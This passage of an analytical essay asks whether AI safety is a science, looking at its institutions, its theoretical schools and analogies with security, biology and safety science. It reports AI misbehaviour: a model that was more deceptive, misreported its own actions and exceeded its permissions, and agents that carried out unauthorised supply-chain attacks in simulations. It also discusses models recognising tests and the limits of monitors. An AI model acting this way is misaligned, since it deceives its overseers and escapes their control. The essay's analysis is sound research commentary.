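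Chen and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, saying that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that if a failure has no benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their "deception" benchmarks test whether a model under pressure says something it knows to be false, which is different from deceptive alignment. An agent could raise a score for deceptive alignment by making the model better at recognising the test.

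## How researchers organise and divide the field

People had to agree on what counted as a failure before Chen and colleagues could set their agents to work, and that kind of agreement needs a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini require only a cohesive community for a discipline, but sociologists usually expect institutions too: departments that hire specialists, degrees that train them, and journals and societies that judge their work. AI safety has some of these, in unusual forms.

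### Conferences, training and money

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. AI ethics has had two large ones of its own, AIES and FAccT, since 2018, but no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. This made the two fields awkward to compare. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of both conferences, a total of 1,770 papers. For safety, they added papers from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers to those in their earlier review, for a total of 1,780. Papers therefore often counted as safety because of who wrote them, whereas the ethics papers were selected by conference.

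A few meetings come close to being safety conferences. SaTML covers secure and trustworthy machine learning, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference for both the safety and ethics communities, and ILIAD attracts alignment theorists.

Training also happens largely outside ordinary degrees. A few universities, such as York, train doctoral students in safe AI, but MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a better-known route, pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that MATS applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Much of the field's money comes from a few donors. The largest donor the article describes, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups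 working on advanced AI.

Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. People must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The Alignment Forum therefore serves some of the functions of a learned society, though it has no equivalent of formal peer review.

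Governments have set up more conventional institutions for the field, but two of them dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test advanced models.

### Who works with whom

CSET's brief *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by how they cite one another, regardless of subject. CSET searched this map for clusters related to robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system has to learn what its objective should be. The brief describes AI safety as a research field "or set of research fields" emerging within machine learning, and calls the term a catch-all without clear boundaries.

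A citation map is useful here because it groups papers by their references rather than by anyone's opinion about who belongs together. But CSET chose the three areas in advance, and the map covers only scholarly literature, so it would exclude an argument on a forum.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and 9.5% were mixed.

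They limited the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 were between one of each.

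That calculation does not allow for authors who do both, yet 51% of the authors in this group had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out these authors' collaborations or assigned each author to one side. Either way, the "over 80%" figure overstates how clean the division is.

The labels probably inflate the figure as well. Each author's label comes from the keywords in that author's papers, so two people who write all their papers together automatically get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this agreement along with any real preference for working with people who share one's label. A better test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute the authors' labels.

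Their claim that a few people hold the two communities together needs similar care. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but also on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. The evidence that the communities are far apart is more convincing, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

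The study gives good reason to think that safety and ethics researchers form partly separate groups, but it doesn't compare safety researchers with other machine learning researchers. The papers' venues are better evidence on that question. By Roytburg and Miller's count, the three specialised conferences in their sample published about 1,600 papers in total. Even if all of those dealt with safety or ethics, about three-quarters of the 6,442 papers must have come from general conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing.

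Close-knit groups of authors are also common in established parts of AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mapped collaboration among the 150 leading authors in each of several subfields, including computer vision and language processing. In 2000–2004, the networks were scattered and had no core. By 2020–2024, each had stable central clusters with stronger links between them. If safety researchers now have a core, they may simply be following the usual path of a growing subfield.

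### A culture partly outside the university

Co-authorship records miss people who share ideas without writing papers together. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked for these ties in online forums, careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. An epistemic culture is the set of practices and values a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism and concern about human extinction have become a single "AI safety epistemic community", whose research and recruitment reinforce each other.

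They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce risks from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. By then the same community has influenced what the student works on and reads, and which risks the student considers most serious.

Ahmed and colleagues describe one part of the field well, but they set out to study only that part. On a broad definition, a researcher who makes image classifiers more robust also does AI safety, even if they have never heard of longtermism. The shared moral outlook is therefore a feature of one influential community and isn't evidence that everyone who works on safety shares a theory.

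The community's separation has practical causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is a very long time in the field. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine learning conferences. They usually said they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write such papers, or are too busy.

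Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming" AI systems, which pursue hidden goals, to the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect scheming may read too much into their results. Replication within such a close group supports a result less strongly than replication by outsiders, though the ties between authors don't make the result false.

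AI safety researchers form their own social community, though much of their technical work still appears at machine learning conferences. They also disagree about theory.

### Any agent, or the networks that exist

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical results about goal-directed agents, however those agents are built. Researchers in prosaic alignment try to align systems made with existing machine learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

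One argument for starting with agents is that some failures would also corrupt the evidence needed to correct them. Researchers often illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond while people check it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond, and the system puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. If the photograph is good enough, people will give the system the same feedback as they would if the diamond were safe, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The problem of getting a system to report what it knows in such cases is called eliciting latent knowledge.

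John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thinks most researchers avoid problems of this kind. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) calls his hope that alignment would soon become a mature science "basically dead" and compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.

He explains this mainly by selection. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same time on an easier problem, gets results, and receives funding to continue. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one produce a visible result, and the rest leave. After two years, one person is still working on the hard problem and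 64 on the easy one, regardless of which problem matters more.

Wentworth adds that people avoid a problem when they see no way to begin, and justify avoiding it afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community.

The selection argument is persuasive as an explanation of why a field ignores hard problems. As he acknowledges, it would work just as well if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show that the field should stop ignoring the hard ones. He deliberately leaves that part of the case to other essays. His claim about physicists depends largely on his own experience of who makes progress, and people who already agree with him about the core problems would tend to recognise progress on them.

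One reply to Wentworth reverses his history of the field. On this account, early arguments about dangerous AI relied on loose analogies with evolution and on convenient assumptions, such as agents with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Neural networks have neither, and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. Even a correct theorem about ideal agents might be useless if nobody could apply it to a network. The field's biggest mistake, in this view, was waiting too long to start experimenting on real models.

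Somebody else objected that the two sides may mean different things by "alignment". Stopping a chatbot from insulting people is very different from controlling a system that can outwit everyone who tests it, and success at the first might be little evidence that anyone can do the second.

Drexler argues that people who study AI safety too readily assume that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as single actors that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such ancestry. This is a good objection to treating a theory of agents as a theory of all advanced AI. It is weaker against theories of systems that developers have deliberately trained to pursue goals over many steps, because the argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on evolution.

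Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, made the original case for prosaic alignment in 2016. He argued that people might build AI as capable as humans by extending known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers already had something definite to study. They could ask how reinforcement learning would go wrong in a very capable system, look for a remedy, and test simple versions straight away. He thought the work would be worthwhile even if it failed, because showing clearly that such systems could not be aligned would give people a reason to coordinate or choose other methods.

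Christiano's prediction has held up well. Even Richard Ngo, a critic of his strategy, accepted in 2026 that people had come much closer to general AI without finding a fundamentally new principle of intelligence. That strengthens the case for studying neural networks, but it doesn't show that alignment methods must be prosaic. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that Christiano's framework left out the possibility that someone could build a system without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" is ambiguous on this point, because "prosaic" can describe either the AI or the alignment.

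Thornley's work on shutdown combines the theory of agents with machine learning. The idea came from a theory of preferences and was put into practice with ordinary reinforcement learning. So far, the theory of agents has produced more of the concepts that machine learning lacked, such as corrigibility, while experiments on real models have produced the regularities that allow quantitative predictions. Neither approach has a long enough record to justify giving up the other.

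### What counts as alignment research

People who disagree about where theory should start may also disagree about whether a given project is alignment research at all. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to settle this in 2024. He doubted the obvious definition, research that makes AI systems more aligned rather than more capable, because he thought effects were a poor guide. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, makes them more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Methods for finding a model's mistakes can supply better training data for the next model. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI is most likely to cause harm.

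He proposed to define alignment research by how people do it, along two dimensions. The first was whether a project deals with a system's average or worst behaviour. The second was whether it tries to make something work, describe behaviour scientifically, or understand the cognition that produces the behaviour. He borrowed the contrast between describing behaviour and understanding cognition from the history of psychology, in which behaviourists studied only what animals and people did, and cognitivists later added theories of what went on in their minds. His examples were as follows.

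| | Average case | Intermediate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Building larger models | Learning from human feedback | Robustness to attack |
| **Science of behaviour** | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science of cognition** | Interpretability based on human concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means limiting the harm a system can do even if it tries to cause harm. He classified research near the bottom right as alignment and research near the top left as capabilities. He put most machine learning in neither category, because it improves performance only in narrow areas.

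The scheme explains why many people see agent foundations and interpretability as related, although one consists largely of proofs and the other of experiments on networks. But it defines a field by its methods, and people can use a deep understanding of cognition for any purpose. A team that worked out how a model plans could use the result to catch dangerous plans or to improve the planning. The scheme also puts learning from human feedback, the best-known alignment method in current use, nearer to the capabilities corner than the alignment corner.

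By 2026, Ngo had given up on the term. He claims that alignment research no longer has a widely shared definition under which it is "robustly good for the world". Most of his evidence is historical. OpenAI researchers who hoped to supervise very capable systems first tried human feedback on simple simulated tasks, then applied it to language models. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has said that this probably exaggerates the gain, because the training aimed to please those same labellers. Another project, WebGPT, let a model search the web, partly on the grounds that this would make it more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

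Ngo finds a similar pattern at DeepMind and Anthropic. He also criticises a style of argument that made it easy to justify almost any project. Some researchers claimed, for example, that faster progress now would use up an "overhang" of readily available improvements and prevent a more sudden jump later. He points out that if people use this argument to speed up algorithms, investment and public interest in turn, very little is left to slow progress later.

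The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied to him under the essay. He agrees that the line between alignment and capabilities doesn't match any deep division, but concludes that researchers who study either will run into questions about the other, and that avoiding those questions makes for bad science. He also defends the work on human feedback as a necessary baseline. If researchers had gone straight to debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them, and had got good results, nobody would have known whether the arguments had helped or whether the person's judgements alone would have done as well.

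He also doesn't think that a commercial benefit counts against safety research. Many of the faults that customers notice are alignment failures, so fixing them will nearly always make a product easier to sell. To show that the work did harm overall, Ngo would need to weigh the faster progress against the benefits. These might include that current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and that they reason in text people can read.

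Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that some of the good outcomes may have been luck. He would rather people judged research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the researchers have integrity. Both sides have a point, but Ngo's reply also weakens his own historical case. If nobody can estimate the net effect of learning from human feedback, nobody can show that it was harmful overall, only that its effects were mixed.

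Another participant, from a Prague group that studies systems of many agents, said that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models better at long tasks and kept them private. The group got no credit for this restraint, while it struggled to find money and keep its staff. This is the kind of selection Wentworth describes, except that it works against caution instead of difficult work.

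Ngo's evidence shows that a researcher's aim does not control how others use a method. This does not settle whether safety theory is a discipline of its own, since toxicology has its own questions even though poisoners use the same facts about the body. The evidence does support part of the applied view, because the methods that moved so easily from safety teams into products were machine learning methods.

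### Whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

Alignment researchers often explain such disagreements by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that a science matures when its members come to share a paradigm, an impressive achievement that serves as their model of a good problem and a good solution. Scientists then do "normal science", solving puzzles defined by the paradigm and mostly leaving its foundations alone. If enough puzzles remain unsolved, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and may eventually adopt a different one.

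Electricity in the early eighteenth century is one of Thomas Kuhn's examples of a field before it has a shared paradigm. There were almost as many theories as leading experimenters, and each writer felt he had to start again from first principles. That changed after Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, convincingly enough for others to build on his account.

The comparison fits alignment in some ways. Adam Shimi, a researcher trained in theoretical computer science, contrasts alignment with complexity theory, which studies how hard different problems are to compute. Everyone in complexity theory recognises the main kinds of result, so a reader can see what a new one contributes without knowing who wrote it. With a new alignment post, readers often have to work out which school its author belongs to before they can judge what the post is for. Researchers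 also haven't agreed on what would count as solving alignment.

Other parts of the field already look like normal science. Teams that followed up the first experiments on over-optimisation and emergent misalignment varied the models, data or training methods, and could tell fairly easily whether the effect had recurred. These groups share example problems and standards, but take both mostly from machine learning.

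Kuhn softened the distinction in a 1969 postscript, where he wrote that the rival schools of an immature science also have paradigms, and that maturity changes the kind of paradigm so that puzzle-solving becomes possible. By that standard, "pre-paradigmatic" is too simple a description of alignment, because it fits the question of how to align systems much more capable than people but not the measurement of particular failures in existing models.

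A paradigm might not give Wentworth what he wants, either. Kuhn observed that a paradigm helps scientists partly by directing them to problems they can expect to solve with the tools they have, and that it can cut them off from other problems that matter to society. He gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of urgent problems that may not be puzzles in this sense. Searching under the streetlight, as Wentworth calls it, is therefore close to Kuhn's normal science.

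Shimi objects that a single paradigm would be premature. He sees two obvious candidates. One is for researchers to focus on a basic idea, such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make alignment easy. But new sciences often replace their first ideas, which can take decades or even centuries, and AI may not leave that much time. The other is for researchers to fix their assumptions about what advanced systems will be like and what it means for them to behave well. This would give everyone a well-defined problem, but possibly the wrong one.

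Shimi would separate research on what future systems will be like, research on what good behaviour means, and attempts to find a solution given some answer to both. Several paradigms could then exist side by side, and each proposed solution would state its assumptions. Readers doubted that anyone was campaigning for a single paradigm, and one remarked that a shared framework of this kind is itself a step towards one, which Shimi largely accepted. His scheme seems useful mainly for finding where two research programmes disagree. Wentworth and his critics, for instance, differ first about what future systems will be like, and only then about methods.

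Kuhn's theory of paradigms describes sciences whose members want to understand nature and largely choose their own problems. Safety researchers want to produce systems that do not cause harm, and much of their agenda depends on what other people decide to build. Kuhn himself wrote that engineers and many doctors have to take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve them. He also thought that specialist journals, societies and places in the curriculum usually appear when a science gets its first paradigm, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. AI safety belongs with those exceptions, so neither its patchy institutions nor its lack of a single paradigm is good evidence that it is an immature science.

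## How other fields work without general laws

Medicine, one of the exceptions Kuhn allowed, has very few general laws, but doctors still cure many diseases. If other fields do as well with so few, the lack of laws may matter less for AI safety than it seems to. Computer security is the closest comparison, because its researchers also study software that people keep changing and have to deal with attackers. Biology and safety science are less similar, but there have been open arguments about whether biology can have laws and whether safety science has anything to study.

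### The Pentagon's question

In 2010 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether computer security could become a science. The department complained that nobody could reliably predict or measure security, or even tell whether a change to a network made it more secure or less. One of its nine questions was whether cyberspace has "laws of nature" that could form the basis of a science.

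JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) concluded that cyber-security has no intrinsic laws and is "essentially an applied science" that draws on the mathematics of computer science. People built the whole environment, so nature puts few limits on what attackers or defenders can do. Attackers are also intelligent and change their methods when the defences change.

Security therefore tends to decay even if nobody changes the system. The original Unix operating system allowed about 2^53 different passwords, which seemed plenty at the time. By 2010 a single processor core could try about 2^25 guesses a second, so a thousand cores could try every password in 2^28/1,000 seconds, or about three days. A once-true statement about how long the passwords would resist attack had become false, even though the passwords hadn't changed.

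JASON still expected significant progress, partly because of what other sciences have achieved. Medicine has no single measure of health, so nobody can say exactly how much healthier one person is than another, but doctors have eliminated some diseases. Weather forecasting is based entirely on physics, yet forecasters still can't see far ahead, so having the laws doesn't guarantee the predictions. JASON gave the highest priority to the more modest goal of agreeing on how to run and report experiments so that other people could reproduce them.

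### Schneider's predictive laws

Fred Schneider, a Cornell computer scientist listed on JASON's 2010 agenda as one of the group's briefers, was more ambitious. His *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011) called for a body of laws that developers could use to predict the consequences of their design choices. He thought a law needs predictive power but doesn't have to look like an equation in physics. A typical law would be that a certain class of defences enforces a certain class of policies despite a certain class of attacks.

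One of his examples concerns reference monitors, such as firewalls, which watch a program's operations and stop it before it breaks a rule. A monitor has to decide from what the program has done so far in the current run. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only rules that a single run can break at a definite point. "Never send a message after reading file F" qualifies, but "Answer every request eventually" doesn't, because however long a request has waited, the program might still answer it.

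A monitor can't enforce a rule against revealing a secret, for a different reason. Suppose a program prints 0 in one run and 1 in another. It is leaking if it copies a secret digit but not if it picks digits at random, and the two cases can look the same in any one run. A monitor could block every output that might depend on the secret, but it would also block many harmless ones. A designer who knows the law can see this trade-off before building anything. The law also suggested a new kind of defence, in which a tool writes the monitor's checks into the program itself.

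JASON and Schneider disagree less than their answers suggest, because Schneider's laws are theorems about computation, and JASON had recommended using that kind of mathematics. It is fair to ask whether these laws belong to security at all. Schneider raises the objection himself in a later set of slides, *Science of Security*, where he asks whether this is "just" computer science.

He replies that standard results in computer science sometimes fail for security. For example, if a program meets an ordinary specification, so does any version of it that allows only some of the same runs. That does not hold for confidentiality. A program that prints a random digit, 0 or 1, reveals nothing about a secret digit. A version that always prints the secret digit does only what the original could have done, but it reveals the secret. Theorists needed a richer description of programs to deal with this,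 so work on an applied problem added to the basic theory. The addition was still mathematics of a kind that computer scientists recognise.

The same slides include a law that failed. In the Bell–LaPadula model of classified document handling, published in 1973, users may read only documents at or below their own clearance and write only to those at or above it. Researchers used such rules to define a secure system until 1985, when John McLean described a system that satisfied the definition and protected nothing. In his system, the first request for access lowers every user and document to the bottom level, after which everyone can read everything without breaking a rule. The mathematics was sound, but the definition didn't restrict how the levels could change.

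### Proofs about models and facts about systems

Herley and van Oorschot concluded in their 2017 review that there was no agreement on what a "science of security" would be. Even among the judges of an annual prize for the best paper in the field, some cared most about reproducibility, some hoped for a unifying theory, and others wanted hypotheses and designed experiments. Because the goal was so vague, any researcher could assume that their existing work was what the funders wanted.

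Their more serious complaint is that researchers treat proofs about a mathematical model as facts about a real system. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, already had a security proof when researchers found a way to recover parts of its encrypted messages. The proof's model left out how real software reacts differently to different faults in a message. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch the reactions, and extract a little information at a time.

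This complaint applies to Schneider's laws too. His theorem is certain to hold for a monitor that sees every relevant operation, but only testing can show whether a particular firewall sees them all. The theorem is still useful because, as Herley and van Oorschot themselves say, a proof leaves the doubt mostly in its assumptions, so engineers know what to check.

They also point out that observation can show that a system has failed but never that it is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that some precaution is necessary for security. Precautions therefore pile up. In the late 1970s, for instance, researchers recommended that passwords mix letters, digits and special characters. The same researchers recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to find out whether the rules about characters worked. Hardly anyone checked for three decades, and when people did, they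 found that the rules didn't have the predicted effect.

### Mechanisms in place of laws

Herley and van Oorschot thought a search for laws like those of physics would probably be fruitless. In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym agreed that security researchers shouldn't envy physicists, but argued that Herley and van Oorschot's review relied on an outdated philosophy in which scientists mostly try to refute universal statements. Biologists and sociologists more often explain a phenomenon by finding its mechanism, a set of parts organised so that their activities and interactions produce it.

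Someone investigating a break-in on a company's network needs general knowledge about attacks but doesn't need a law that holds for every attack. The investigator knows that an attacker typically reaches a target, exploits a weakness in it, and then uses the access. Each stage can happen in several ways, so the investigator looks for evidence of each. They might find that an employee visited a web page that attacked the browser, and then trace the harmful code to the site that supplied it so the company can block that site.

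Mechanisms can also help explain why a regularity stops holding. Spring and colleagues describe a meter that shows people how strong their new password is. People chose better passwords with it in a laboratory experiment, but it had no discernible effect in a field study of low-value accounts, so "strength meters improve passwords" would be a poor law. A likely mechanism is that people make an effort only for accounts they care about. If so, the meter should help more at a bank than on a discussion forum, which researchers could test.

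Spring and colleagues reply convincingly that a field can be scientific without universal laws, but this is less helpful with the Pentagon's practical complaint. Understanding how a known attack works doesn't necessarily let anyone predict how often such attacks will succeed next year or what a new one will look like. Spring and colleagues accept that results in security are often fragile and tied to their context. They would rather ask why a scientific process gives unsatisfactory results than whether it counts as scientific. That seems a better question, but asking it doesn't improve the results.

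### What came of the search for laws

In its research plan of December 2011, the American government aimed to develop "a body of laws that apply to real-world settings" within ten years. The National Security Agency (NSA) paid for research centres at four universities, a series of meetings and the annual prize. In 2012, a former research director warned in the agency's magazine, The Next Wave, that progress would be "unpredictable, uneven, and slower than we want".

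By 2015 the NSA was claiming early success, though Herley and van Oorschot thought it had little evidence. They found no clear way in which work under the "science of security" label was more scientific than other security research. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, *A Science of Cyber – Security?*, Schneider wrote that the field still lacked the science base he wanted, and that defenders mostly patched systems after each new attack. The ten years ended in 2021, and security researchers still do not seem to have a body of laws they generally accept.

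Some security practices have improved without a general law. In 2017 the American standards agency NIST advised against requiring special characters in passwords, though its earlier guidance had encouraged such rules. The evidence came from studies of the passwords people actually choose.

### Biology and its accidents

In its answer to the Pentagon, JASON assumed that biology has laws, as physics and chemistry do. The philosopher John Beatty had denied this in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995). He argued that some generalisations about living things really belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, while the distinctively biological ones describe what evolution happened to produce. Because evolution could have produced something else, and still may, he didn't think the biological ones counted as laws.

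One of his examples is Mendel's first law. An animal has two copies of most genes and, on average, passes each copy to half its offspring. The rule holds very widely, but it depends on a kind of cell division that evolved, and genes that break the rule evolve too. A male fruit fly with one copy of a set of genes called Segregation Distorter passes it to nearly all his offspring.

Elliott Sober replied in 1997 that a contingent rule may have a law behind it. If Mendel's rule holds because certain conditions arose, then "wherever those conditions arise, the rule holds" could be a law, even though the conditions are an accident of history.

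Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females has this conditional form. Suppose 50 males and 100 females produce 200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average four young each and the females two. Parents who produce more sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is inherited, males become more common until the numbers are equal. The argument assumes that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise and that animals mate throughout the population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers mate with their sisters before the females leave, so mothers need only a few sons and produce mostly daughters.

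Beatty could answer that Fisher's argument is mathematics, and that only fieldwork can show which species meet its conditions. I think the dispute is then mostly about the word "law", because a biologist can use the argument either way. Spring and colleagues cite the philosopher Sandra Mitchell for a similar view. She thinks how people use a generalisation, and whether they know where it applies, matter more than whether it is universal.

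Biologists rely on models such as Fisher's, and on knowledge of mechanisms, for much of the explanation and prediction that general laws would otherwise provide. In fruit flies, Segregation Distorter disables sperm that carry the rival chromosome, but only if that chromosome has enough copies of a particular stretch of DNA. A geneticist who knows this can predict which flies will break Mendel's rule, and couldn't do so from the rule alone.

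### Studying accidents that do not happen

Safety science has had a more basic argument, about whether safety can be studied scientifically at all. In *Is Safety a Subject for Science?* (2014), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel observed that people usually define safety as the absence of accidents or of unacceptable risk. Scientists normally study something that is present, but a researcher who studies accidents is studying cases where safety was absent. If one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, the researcher examines that one and learns little from the other 9,999. Hollnagel proposed defining safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and studying how people make everyday work go right.

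The risk researcher Terje Aven defended the field in *What Is Safety Science?*, published in the same issue of *Safety Science*. He treats safety as the opposite of risk, and people can study a plant's risks even if it has never had an accident. He says safety science includes both knowledge about particular hazards, such as how fire spreads through a tunnel, and general concepts and methods for assessing and managing risk. Researchers can find out that one method works better than another, even though the methods are not laws of nature.

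Aven's defence seems right, and absence is probably a smaller obstacle than Hollnagel suggests. Medical researchers measure the infections that a vaccine prevents by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people. But this only works if enough unvaccinated people fall ill, so safety engineers need other methods for very rare accidents.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example. After two broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put the fuselage of another in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flying would. The metal gave way after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had designed the cabin to withstand about two and a half times its normal pressure, but that margin was for a single large load, and many small loads had weakened the metal.

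Later designers routinely tested airliners for fatigue, and standards required this even of companies that had never had an accident caused by fatigue. Engineers also still use safety margins. American rules generally require an airliner's structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, to allow for errors in the calculations and flaws in the materials. These practices required a good deal of physics but no general law of aircraft safety.

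### What carries over to AI

AI safety faces almost the same problem with attackers as computer security. People look for prompts that get round a model's safety training and try new ones when developers block the old ones, so a good score against known attacks can go out of date, just as the Unix passwords did. AI safety researchers also have to consider, as security researchers rarely do, that the protected system itself may be an opponent if it has learned to pursue goals of its own.

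Schneider's theorem about monitors covers any program, including an AI agent. A monitor can stop an agent from opening the payroll file, but it can't exactly enforce the rule that the agent must behave in real use as it does in tests, because a violation shows only when two runs are compared, and each may look acceptable alone. Developers could restrict the agent so tightly that the difference wouldn't matter, but they would lose some of its useful behaviour. The theorem doesn't predict how often agents will behave differently in use than in tests, so researchers still need experiments to find out.

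AI safety also studies artefacts that change, which puts it in a worse position than biology. Geneticists can go on using Mendel's rule because cell division changes very slowly, whereas developers replace their models within months. Knowledge of a mechanism stays useful for longer than a measured failure rate if later models share the mechanism. Soligo and colleagues used one internal direction to suppress emergent misalignment in models trained on different data, which is encouraging, but researchers have to check for that direction again in each new family of models.

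AI safety mostly lacks long accident records and stable designs. Tests on one Comet airliner were informative about the others because the manufacturer built them alike, and metal fatigue works in much the same way in later airliners. An incident involving one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may have different training data, tools and users. Hollnagel's advice to study success also has a problem, because a model that recognises tests can produce a long record of successes that may not show how it behaves outside tests.

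Safety margins are also hard to transfer because they require a scale of measurement. An engineer can make a wing 50% stronger than it has to be, but nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 50% more honest than necessary. Standards for experiments look easier to transfer. JASON wanted security researchers to state the starting conditions, the attacks they allowed and the exact security goal, and an AI safety researcher can do the same without a general law.

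## What the lack of general laws changes in AI safety

Careful reporting lets other people repeat an experiment on the same model, but without general laws they still can't predict what the next model will do, so they may have to repeat the tests on every new model. Developers may also have to argue for the safety of each system separately, institutions may struggle to tell good research from bad, and auditors may have nothing to compare a test result with.

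Problems that seem to come from the lack of general laws could have other causes. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, gives both technical and institutional reasons why the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to manage. New abilities can appear unpredictably, researchers understand little of how models work inside, and tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Developers also have reasons to keep information to themselves, and fast development puts pressure on them to hurry. A general law would not remove those institutional causes, so some of these problems might remain even if researchers had one.

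### Testing each model again

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company's internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The tests also found that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back.

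According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult. This persistence may be connected to its unauthorised actions, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle has more chances to pass the point where it should have asked. Mint describes OpenAI's choice as one between persistence and staying within authorised limits. With a general law, engineers could predict how much unauthorised action to expect for a given gain in persistence. Without one, OpenAI had to build and test the model to find out.

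Even a rough law would save a lot of testing. Suppose tests show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, and researchers know that the rate at most doubles from one model to the next. They could then conclude that the next model's rate is below 0.2% without testing it.

That rule would probably be false, though. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations in which agents could carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do this than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

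Even with general laws, AI developers would still need to test their models. Aircraft manufacturers test every new design, but physics lets them test a few cases and calculate many others. AI developers have no comparable way to apply earlier results to a new model.

Frequent releases make repeated testing more of a burden. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September, and its successor was due about a month later. If developers released a new model every five years, testing each one from scratch would be expensive but manageable.

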